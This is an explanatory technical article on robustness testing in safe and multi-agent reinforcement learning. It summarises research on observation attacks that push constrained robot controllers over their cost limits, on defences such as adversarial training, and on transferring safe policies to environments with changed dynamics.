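# Robustness testing in safe and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how the benchmarks differ

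## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints, teams of agents and robustness tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, called the environment, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and traffic signals this way, mostly in simulation, because thousands of failures cost much less in software than on hardware.

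Training conditions rarely match the conditions of use. Sensors drift, motors wear, and floors may be more slippery than in the simulator. A robustness test measures how much of a trained agent's performance remains under such differences. This is fairly simple with one agent and one reward. It is harder in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must respect a limit while it earns reward, and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents are trained and the result depends on all of them.

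### A walking robot as a decision process

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard simulated environment in which an agent controls a flat, two-legged robot that can move forwards, backwards, up and down, but not sideways. Every 0.008 seconds the agent reads 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and the speeds of these parts. It then outputs six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hip, knee and ankle. The reward for each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. It ends early if the robot falls, meaning that the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or its tilt exceeds one radian. The torque penalty never exceeds 0.006 a step, so a robot that walks for the whole episode at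 2 metres per second earns a total reward of about 3,000.

Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The walker fits this assumption well, since its present positions and speeds, together with the action, determine how it moves next.

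The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, usually a neural network. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and for the walker 100 steps take less than a second.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the usual starting point for learning such a policy. It runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better ones more likely. A single large update can ruin a policy, so PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20 per cent from its old value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on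 seven simulated robots, including the walker, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

### Adding a limit

The *Safe Velocity* tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite for safe reinforcement learning, have a cost signal as well as a reward. The cost is 1 on every step in which the robot moves faster than a threshold and 0 otherwise. The walker's reward does not discourage it from running as fast as it can. Its threshold is 2.3415 metres per second, set at half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps.

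A Markov decision process with such a cost and a cost limit d is a constrained Markov decision process. Writing C(π) for the expected sum of costs, defined in the same way as the return, the problem in Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, is:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still do badly in some episodes. Suppose d is 25, and a walker speeds on 240 steps in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average cost is 24, so it passes. Definitions also differ in what they average over. The one above averages over starting states, while Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, require the expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state. In their experiments, however, they follow most of the field. They add up each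 episode's cost without a discount, average over test episodes (128 in their case) and call the policy safe if the result is below 25. The discount makes a large difference, since a walker that speeds on every step has an undiscounted cost of 1,000 and a discounted cost of about 100 at γ = 0.99.

Most baseline algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that training itself adjusts. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

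min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The policy is trained to maximise return minus λ times the excess cost, C(π) − d. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ in proportion to C(π) − d, but never lets it go below zero. While the walker breaks the limit, λ rises and the penalty for speeding grows. Once the cost is under the limit, λ falls and the policy can again gain from moving faster. PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO to this penalised objective and updates λ alongside the policy.

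OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, shows the effect on the speed-limited walker after ten million training steps with d = 25. Plain PPO had a mean return of 6,240 at a mean cost of 903, so it was speeding on about nine steps in ten. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean return of 2,982 at a mean cost of 13.5. A robot that held exactly the permitted speed for a whole episode would get a return of about 3,340, so most of the lost return is due to the limit itself rather than the algorithm. But PPO-Lagrangian is less reliably safe than its mean cost suggests. The standard deviation of the cost was 14.6, so a cost one standard deviation above the mean is over the limit of 25.

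Part of that unevenness comes from the method. The multiplier λ keeps growing for as long as the cost is too high, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and then pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks, the policy speeds up, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and his co-authors recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error, and they damped it by making λ respond also to the current violation and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem of methods with a single multiplier. Because the cost oscillates, whether a policy is safe in a test can depend on when training stopped. λ also acts only during training, so if conditions change afterwards, nothing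 in the method pushes the cost back down.

### Two legs, two agents

The Farama Foundation's multi-agent *Walker2d* divides control of the same walker between two agents, one for each leg, with three torques each. Each agent observes the torso and its own joints in full, but by default only the positions of the neighbouring joints, not their speeds. Both agents receive the same reward, and the episode ends for both at once.

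The formal model for a team of agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a joint action with one action per agent, a rule for the next state given the joint action, one shared reward, and a private observation for each agent. Each agent must choose from its own history of observations, because a single observation may not reveal the state. An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but solving the team version exactly takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical algorithms therefore look for good policies without guaranteeing the best one.

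Many multi-agent algorithms use extra information in training that the agents will not have later, mainly through a centralised critic. A critic is a second network that estimates the expected return, which the algorithm uses to judge actions while the policy learns. A centralised critic sees either what all the agents see and do or the full state of the simulator. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own observations. Another common technique is parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same network and learn from one another's data. For example, if each leg of a simulated walker is an agent, the two legs could share one network and still apply different torques because they receive different observations.

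Three multi-agent baselines appear often. Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO) is PPO with a centralised critic. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that sees only that agent's own observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG) also trains with a centralised critic, but its policies output a single action instead of a probability for each, and it learns from a stored pool of past experience. Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though later methods still use its centralised critic.

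The benefit of the centralised critic depends on the task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), the two PPO variants, MAPPO and IPPO, performed almost alike on most maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points with five players and IPPO averaged 20.8.

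### The parts of a robustness test

Anyone testing such a policy has to choose what to perturb, how strongly, by what means, at what stage, and how to score the outcome. Published results often differ on several of these choices, which makes them hard to compare.

A robustness test can distort what the agent observes, alter an action after the agent chooses it and before it is executed, or change the environment itself, such as the friction of the floor or the length of the robot's torso. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls each perturbing module a disruptor. It also allows a false reward signal, which matters only while the agent is still learning.

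A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 0.1 when perturbing every agent in a team and ε = 0.2 when perturbing only one. It perturbs actions by mixing a disruptive policy, with weight ε, into the agent's own policy, with weight 1 − ε. For observations, the effect of the same ε can vary greatly with the quantity being perturbed. An error of 0.1 in the walker's torso height is 10 centimetres, on a body that starts at 1.25 metres and counts as fallen at 0.8. The same error in forward speed is hardly noticeable at 5 metres per second. Unless the tester first puts all observations on a common scale, a single ε is a poor measure of how hard the test is.

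Within the budget, the change may be random or adversarial. Random perturbation draws noise from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and represents ordinary wear and sensor error. An adversary looks for the change that does the most harm. Li and colleagues use random noise and two kinds of adversary. The greedy adversary has access to the policy network and uses gradients to find a damaging distortion for the current step. The other is a trained agent, which can accept a step that looks harmless now to cause a fall later. A policy that copes with noise may still fail against either adversary, because noise seldom produces the one combination of errors that makes it fall.

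The timing of the perturbation affects what a robustness test measures. With in-training perturbation, the agent is exposed to the disturbance both while it learns and in the final test, so it has a chance to adapt. With post-training perturbation, it encounters the disturbance only in the test. Li and colleagues test cooperative policies this way, and they separately measure how well a team recovers once the disturbance has stopped, which they call resilience.

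Robustness scores are either averages or worst cases. For a set U of perturbations, the average score is the expected return over all u in U, and the worst-case score is the lowest return that any u in U produces. Suppose the walker earns 5,000 on nine kinds of floor but falls at once on the tenth, earning 300. Its average of 4,530 looks good, but its worst case is 300. For changes to the environment, Li and colleagues draw 50 random settings of quantities such as mass and velocity and report the worst result. This is a sensible estimate of the minimum over the whole set, but the true minimum may be lower and cannot be higher.

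A safety limit or a team of agents complicates each of these choices. The speed-limited walker is scored on both return and cost. If its speed sensor reads too low, the robot may run faster than it should, raising its return while its cost exceeds the limit of 25. An adversary built to reduce return would not be rewarded for finding that failure. When a separate agent controls each leg, the tester must decide whether to disturb one leg or both. Even a leg with perfect sensors and motors can stumble if its partner behaves differently than it did in training. It is still an open question what a robustness test has to perturb and measure in these settings.

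## Observation errors that make a safe policy break its constraint

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal account of how false sensor readings can push a policy like the speed-limited walker's over its cost limit, and it includes measurements of the effect on simulated robots. Most earlier research on attacks against reinforcement learning counted an attack as successful when it reduced return.

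In this setting, the adversary changes only the observation that the policy receives. The robot's true state, the simulator's physics and the rule for counting cost stay the same. The policy acts as it was trained to, but in response to a false observation. Changed dynamics and noisy cost signals need separate tests.

### Tempting policies

A tempting policy is one that earns more return than the best policy within the cost limit. The walker trained with plain PPO is an example, since it earned nearly twice what a robot that keeps to the speed limit can earn. Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one within it.

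Whether a task has tempting policies depends on the limit. With a limit of 1,000 on a 1,000-step episode, the walker could speed on every step without exceeding the limit, so ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. Liu and colleagues consider only tasks where tempting policies exist, since the constraint makes no difference in the others.

In such a task, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit d. If a safe policy's expected cost is below d, using a tempting policy in some episodes can raise the average return without breaking the limit, because the tempting policy earns more. For example, suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy has an average cost of 3, and the tempting policy has an average cost of 103. Using the tempting policy in each episode with probability 0.02 raises the average return, and the average cost becomes 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 103 = 5, which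 is still allowed.

The argument needs a policy that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and stick to the outcome throughout, which a network that takes only the current state as input cannot do. Liu and colleagues remark that ordinary policies can also reach the boundary in most environments, but they prove the result only for the larger class that includes these coin-tossing policies.

If a policy's expected cost is already at the limit, any observation error that raises that cost, however slightly, makes the policy unsafe. Any error that raises its expected return also makes it unsafe, because the policy acting on false readings then has a higher expected return than the best safe policy, and every policy that does so breaks the limit. An adversary can therefore make the policy unsafe by raising its reward, without any information about the constraint, and an operator who watches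 the return sees a robot doing well. Liu and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle arriving late looks faulty, but one arriving early rarely does. They call an attack effective if it raises cost, and stealthy if it does not lower return.

### Five ways to corrupt an observation

The study compares five adversaries with the same perturbation budget, ε. Each may replace the true state s with any false observation s̃ that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate.

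The random adversary draws the observation s̃ uniformly from B(s). The maximum action difference adversary, which comes from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning, searches B(s) for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. Its adaptive form does this only in states where the policy's expected future cost is high, which in the experiments meant the tenth of states with the highest expected future cost.

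The remaining two are Liu and colleagues' own. They use one critic for cost and one for reward. Let Q_c(s, a) be the discounted cost to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and let Q_r(s, a) be the same for reward. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward adversaries choose:

ν_MC(s) = argmax over s̃ in B(s) of E[ Q_c(s, ã) ], with ã drawn from π(· | s̃)

ν_MR(s) = argmax over s̃ in B(s) of E[ Q_r(s, ã) ], with ã drawn from π(· | s̃)

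The critic gets the true state s, and only the policy gets a false one. The adversary therefore searches for a false state that makes the policy take the worst, or most rewarding, action for the true state. It does this by following gradients through the critic and the policy for up to 200 steps. This requires access to the policy's internals, which few real attackers have, but assuming such access is reasonable for a tester who owns the policy.

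The formulas only approximate the ideal adversaries, because Q_c and Q_r assume that the perturbation stops after the current step, and both are learned estimates that may be wrong.

### What the attacks did to trained policies

The experiments used PPO-Lagrangian, with the damped multiplier of Stooke et al., on tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite of simulated robots with safety constraints. A car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" each learned two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a large circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, so the robot has to cut off the sides. The cost limit was 5 in every task. Each number below is a mean over 5 training seeds and 50 test episodes per policy.

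| Task (ε) | No attack: return / cost | Maximum cost: return / cost | Maximum reward: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (0.05) | 561 / 0.16 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run (0.025) | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run (0.025) | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle (0.05) | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle (0.025) | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
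| Ant-Circle (0.025) | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

The effect is clearest in Car-Run, where the car stayed far below the cost limit without an attack. Under the maximum-reward attack, its cost was 184 in a 200-step episode and its return rose by 11 per cent, so a benchmark that reports only return would show the attack as an improvement.

The theory does not fully explain this result, because it describes a policy whose cost is exactly at the limit, and this policy had a cost of 0.16 when 5 was allowed. The likely reason is that the car was far below the cost limit but driving very close to the speed limit. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, even if the car is only slightly too fast. An 11 per cent gain in return, most of it from extra distance, was enough to put the car over the speed limit for almost the whole episode.

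Attacks that lowered return did not make the policies break their constraints. The maximum action difference attack cut the car's return in Car-Run from 561 to 501, but its cost also fell, from 0.16 to 0.04. The largest change in action is usually a bad action for driving fast, and a slow car does not break the speed limit. Liu and colleagues also ran an adversary that minimises return. In Ant-Run it cut return from 703 to 498, a successful attack by the usual standard for robust reinforcement learning, but the cost was only 0.03, so the policy remained safe.

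Action difference is not always harmless, though. Its plain form produced a cost of 48 in Drone-Run and 42 in Drone-Circle. The adaptive form, which Liu and colleagues present as the stronger attack, raised cost more than the plain form in only half the tasks. It did so in the car and ant tasks other than Ant-Run, but raised cost less in Ant-Run and both drone tasks. In Drone-Run it produced a cost of 1.8, compared with 48 for the plain form.

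Random noise is perhaps the most worrying of the five for anyone who expects faulty sensors rather than attackers. It raised average cost to between 14 and 30 in four of the six tasks, against a limit of 5, while return fell by less than 10 per cent in all of them.

Drone-Circle is an exception to the pattern of hidden failure. The maximum-reward attack cut return there by 83 per cent, from 707 to 122, which any monitor would notice. It also raised cost less than the adaptive action-difference attack, which produced a cost of 29 and kept return at 635. A maximum-reward attack is guaranteed to be stealthy only if it raises return, which it failed to do here. A later experiment suggests that return fell because the drone crashed early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested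 a different attack on a Drone-Circle policy that Liu and colleagues had released. As the attack budget ε grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. Cost per step nearly tripled, from 0.092 to 0.264, but total cost fell at the larger budgets because the episodes were so short. A drone that crashes at once collects little reward and little cost, so its low total cost hides a worse failure.

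The table also shows that the maximum-cost adversary does not find the true maximum. In Ant-Run and Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused about twice as much cost, which could hardly happen if the maximum-cost adversary were exact. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the learned critics. The measured costs are therefore a lower bound on the worst case.

### How much harm the theory allows

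Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the damage. These depend on L, a Lipschitz constant that bounds how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, a false reading can shift at most 5 per cent of the probability from some actions to others. The limits also depend on C_m, the largest cost of a single step, and p_s, the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from s.

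If the adversary corrupts one observation and then stops, the expected discounted cost rises by at most:

2Lε ( p_s C_m + γC_m / (1 − γ) )

If it corrupts every observation in the episode, the expected discounted cost is at most:

d + 2LεC_m ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) ( max p_s + γ/(1 − γ) )

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_s = 1, the one-step bound is 0.1 × (1 + 99) = 10. Moving 5 per cent of the probability between outcomes whose costs differ by at most 100 can change the expected cost by at most 5, so the bound is only twice as large as it needs to be.

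With the same numbers, the episode-wide bound is 0.1 × (100 + 1,980) × 100 = 20,800 above the limit. The bound is correct but rules nothing out, because a policy that incurs the maximum cost on every step forever has a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. It drops below 100 only when ε is under about 0.0025, a twentieth of the budget used for the car. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the excess vanishes as ε or L goes to zero, but that doesn't show it is tight for budgets of practical size.

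They also read the p_s term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. This is good advice, but the formula barely supports it at this discount, because reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the last bracket from 100 to 99.

Robustness certification gives a more useful guarantee by calculating how much a particular trained policy can lose. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses convex optimisation to compute a guaranteed minimum return under perturbed observations. Risk-averse training generally gave higher guarantees than ordinary training, especially with large budgets. However, a minimum return would not have caught the Car-Run failure, because return rose in that case. The tester needs a certified maximum on cost to check a safety constraint.

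### Training against the attacks

Both bounds shrink as the policy becomes smoother, so one possible defence is to train the policy to act almost the same on nearby observations. An existing method from ordinary robust reinforcement learning does this by adding a penalty, or regulariser, for the difference between the policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on a corrupted one. Liu and colleagues added this regulariser to PPO-Lagrangian.

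Their own defence is adversarial training, in which the policy learns from episodes where the adversary corrupts its observations. The multiplier λ therefore responds to the cost under attack. The adversary's budget ε starts small and grows during training, because a strong adversary at the beginning would stop the policy from exploring.

For each of the two, the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the higher of the costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

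| Task | Undefended | Regulariser | Adversarial training (maximum reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 14 | 498 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 52 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 600 / 73 | 358 / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 123 / 5.7 |

The regulariser kept return high but did little for safety outside Car-Run, and in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle the cost under attack was higher than with no defence. To try to fix this, Liu and colleagues generated the corrupted observations with their own two adversaries, but in several tasks the policy then learned nothing. In Drone-Run with the maximum-reward adversary, its return was 0.3. They explain that this adversary picks false observations that look like high-reward states. The regulariser then trains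 the policy to act in those states as it does in its actual, lower-reward state, which discourages it from exploring towards high reward.

Adversarial training cut the constraint cost under attack by at least 70 per cent in every task, but in three of the six tasks the cost was still a little above the limit of 5. It also reduced the return by about 10 per cent in Car-Run, 40 per cent in Car-Circle and 50 per cent in Drone-Circle.

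Training against the maximum-cost adversary gave similar results. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under a perfect maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack with the same budget. But in Car-Circle, the policy trained this way had a cost of 1.4 under the maximum-cost attack, well within the limit, and 9.0 under the maximum-reward attack. The guarantee does not hold in practice because the adversary used in training only approximates the perfect attack.

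The Car-Run results also hint at how the defence works. The maximum-reward attack raised the undefended car's return by 64 points and the defended car's by 54, from 498 to 552, but the defended car stayed just below the speed limit and its cost was 0.04. So the attack affects the defended policy almost as much as the undefended one, but the defended car drives more slowly when it is not attacked. If that reading is right, much of the benefit is a safety margin, and a fair comparison would include a policy trained with a lower speed threshold and no adversary.

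Fan and colleagues found similar evidence. They tested Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which happened to drive more slowly (a return of 721 to 794, against 853 for PPO-Lagrangian). Although these policies were trained without an adversary, they incurred no cost under attack up to ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, against 257 for the faster PPO-Lagrangian policy.

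### Later attacks and defences

Liu and colleagues tested their defences at the same ε they had used in training. Fan and colleagues later attacked the released policies at ε = 0.10, which is twice the training ε for the car and four times that for the drone, and the ranking of the defences changed. In Car-Circle, adversarial training lowered cost only from 97 to about 66. In Drone-Run, it raised cost from 66 for the undefended policy to 108 and 210 for its two versions. The regulariser with the maximum-cost adversary lowered cost to 0.8 in Car-Circle and to zero in Drone-Run.

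These figures come from one trained policy per task and defence, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. Fan and colleagues also report that regularisation lowered the return in Drone-Run without an attack, to 553 from 1,137 for the undefended policy. Even so, adversarial training evidently protects against the attack and budget it was trained on, though it may not protect against other attacks or larger budgets.

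Their attack also removes the assumption that the attacker can see inside the policy. It starts from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. From these recordings and a simulator of the same task, the attacker trains three models:

- a score that separates the states in the recordings from the states that a learning agent reaches, as a stand-in for the unknown constraint
- a substitute policy
- a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action

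At each step the attacker searches for the false reading that would lead the substitute policy to the worst-scoring next state, and feeds that reading to the real policy. The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those it also beat the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the real policy's critics. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while return fell from 257 to 247. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack.

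Fan and colleagues then ran the attack on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The attack corrupted the compressed camera and speed readings inside the software, so it assumes that the attacker has compromised the computer rather than the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size.

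All of these adversaries choose each false reading separately, so the error can jump from one step to the next, whereas a drifting sensor's error changes gradually. The attack in *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps each perturbation close to the previous one, within a tolerance that widens over time, and aims for both low return and high cost. The defence trains an extra critic to estimate the highest cost that any allowed perturbation could cause, and applies the cost limit to that estimate. It also limits how strongly rewards may correlate over time and how abruptly their distribution may change, to make the reward harder for an attacker to predict.

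Under the time-linked attack, this defence had lower cost than adversarial training against the maximum-cost attack. Its cost was 1.6 compared with 29 in Ball-Run, where a rolling ball replaces the car, and 3.8 compared with 25 in Ball-Circle. The difference was small in the two car tasks. The adversarially trained policies varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 and 28 in the ball tasks. Under the maximum-cost attack, adversarial training had the lower cost in all four tasks (8.6 compared with 15.6 in Ball-Circle). As in Fan and colleagues' retest, each defence did best against the attack it was designed for.

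Xu and colleagues' Car-Run policy earned a return of 760 without an attack and 900 under the time-linked attack, where its constraint cost was only 0.18. They take this as a sign of robustness. But if the same network can earn 900 at almost no constraint cost when it receives false readings, a safe policy can earn far more than 760, and the defence gave up a good deal of return for its safety.

Teams can fail in the same way. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted the observations of one, two or three of the six agents that together control simulated robotic hands. Their adversary assumes that the other agents will adjust to reduce cost, and looks for actions that do harm anyway. One team, trained using MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier, had zero cost without an attack, under random noise and under the action-difference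 attack. With three agents corrupted, the new attack raised its cost to 21.4, while its return rose from 619 to 627.

The one-step bound for a team grows with the square of the number of corrupted agents, so it allows nine times as much harm from three agents as from one. The measured cost grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one agent to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. Another team, trained with a different algorithm, had a cost of 66 without an attack. Random noise on three of its agents raised this to 129, compared with 130 under the new attack. The return fell from 526 to 497 under noise but rose to 538 under the attack.

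Whether a defence works can also depend on where the error enters. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied entropy regularisation, a common training bonus for keeping a policy's actions varied. Combined with a penalty for breaking constraints, it steered learning towards situations with many safe actions available, and the resulting policies held their constraints better under noise on the actions. Liu and colleagues had varied the same kind of bonus in another safe algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, and tested it with corrupted observations. The largest bonus gave the worst result. In Car-Run, cost under the maximum-cost attack was 168 with the largest bonus and 42 with the smallest. The comparison is imperfect because the policies with the smallest bonus also earned less reward and varied more from seed to seed. Still, a policy with many safe actions available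 can tolerate random errors in its actions, whereas a false observation can make it choose the wrong action every time.

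## Safe policies under changed dynamics

A policy can also break its cost limit when every sensor reading is correct. The same motor command produces a different movement if the robot is heavier than in the simulator, the floor is more slippery or gravity is weaker. A robot that brakes at the distance that worked in training may then stop too late to avoid an obstacle.

### Training a guide and moving it

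Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied transferring agents from a source simulator, where violations do no harm, to a target environment, where they do. They first train a policy called the guide in the source simulator. The guide gets a bonus for covering distance instead of a task reward, and has to keep its expected cost within a limit. Without the bonus, it could meet the limit by standing still. A new policy called the student then learns the task in the target environment. The student controls the robot until the first cost of an episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of that episode. While the cost is too high, the student also earns extra reward for acting like the guide.

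This scheme comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), whose safety guarantee assumes that the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same. Zubia and colleagues drop that assumption and make the guide's training harder, reasoning that an unexpected mass or friction affects a robot much like an unexpected push. In one version, random noise with weight α replaces part of each action. In another, an adversary chooses that part to try to raise the cost. A third version rewards the guide for varying its actions.

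By their theorem, if the guide keeps within its cost limit under all dynamics that differ from the source simulator's by at most δ, and δ is large enough, it also keeps within the limit in every possible version of the target environment. The theorem requires both environments to have the same actions, and the target's cost limit to be no stricter than the source's. It also requires a way to convert target observations into source observations that discards only information irrelevant to future cost, such as the location of a goal. Finally, the differences among the possible target dynamics must be bounded.

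The proof is short because δ is defined as the distance from the source simulator to the farthest version of the target, so a guide that is safe within that distance is also safe in the target. Getting such a guide is harder. An engineer who does not know the target cannot compute δ, Zubia and colleagues give no general formula for how large a δ a given noise weight α covers, and for a large δ there may be no safe policy. The theorem also doesn't cover the student, which controls the agent until the first violation.

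The experiments used a small steerable robot from Safety-Gymnasium in three tasks. The first has one fixed hazard, the second has five hazards that change place, and the third has eight hazards and eight movable vases. Zubia and colleagues tested each guide under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its source value. The table gives the worst-case and average cost over these combinations. The last column shows the guide with the lowest worst-case cost in each task. All three of these guides had trained with random noise.

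| Task | Cost limit | No noise: worst / average | Random noise, α = 0.29: worst / average | Best guide: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 / 317 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 2.3 / 0.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 / 269 | 96 / 18 | 91 / 22 |
| Eight hazards, eight vases | 25 | 537 / 89 | 859 / 168 | 90 / 34 |

Random noise at α = 0.29 nearly solved the first task but made the worst case much worse in the third. Of the 36 guides trained with random or adversarial noise, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the guide trained without noise on the same task. Only two stayed within their limit in the worst case, both in the one-hazard task. In the other two tasks, no guide met the limit even on average. Zubia and colleagues caution that they trained only one batch of guides, so differences between noise weights may be due to chance.

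A guide that is robust to changed dynamics can still make a student less safe. Zubia and colleagues paired the one-hazard guide, which had a worst-case cost of 3.2, with two kinds of student and compared each student's first-epoch cost with that of a student learning alone. In the worst combination of mass and friction, the guide raised the cost by 195 per cent for a student with a randomised policy. For a student with a deterministic policy, it cut the cost by 63 per cent. They point out that a guide that does nothing is safe everywhere but teaches the student nothing. Such a guide may even increase the student's cost, because if it stops the robot after the student has driven into a hazard, the robot stays there and collects more cost.

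They also tracked students through full training in the five-hazard task, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. A student whose guide was trained at α = 0.29 was safe from almost the first epoch and started with a much higher return than a student with an undisturbed guide. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one guide and one set of dynamics.

### Two different worst cases

Zubia and colleagues assume that nobody knows the target dynamics while the guide is training. If an engineer can at least list or bound the possibilities, the aim becomes an optimisation problem, the robust constrained Markov decision process. Let U be the set of possible dynamics, and let J_P(π) and C_P(π) be the return and expected cost of policy π under dynamics P. The problem is:

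maximise over π: min over P in U of J_P(π), subject to: max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d

The minimum and the maximum are taken over the same set, but they can occur at different members of it. For example, suppose a delivery robot trained at friction 1.0 has a cost limit of 25.

| Friction | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 21.0 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 18 |
| 1.25 | 15.5 | 9 |
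| 1.5 | 9.0 | 4 |

The robot slides into obstacles on a slippery floor and moves slowly on a sticky one. If a tester evaluates the policy only in the simulator with the lowest return, at friction 1.5, the cost is 4 and the policy looks safe. Choosing the simulator with the highest cost, at friction 0.5, exposes the violation but misses the loss of more than half the return at friction 1.5. Averaging also hides the violation, because the mean cost over the five floors is 24.6, just within the limit.

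### Why the Lagrangian method has trouble

With a single simulator, return minus λ times cost is the return for a modified reward, r − λc, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. This no longer holds with several possible dynamics, because the worst return and the worst cost can occur in different simulators. For the delivery robot with λ = 0.2, the robust objective combines the two and gives 9 − 0.2 × 58 = −2.6 (leaving out the constant λd). The policy's lowest score in any single simulator is 8.2, at friction 1.5, so training with the modified reward in the worst single simulator would overrate the policy.

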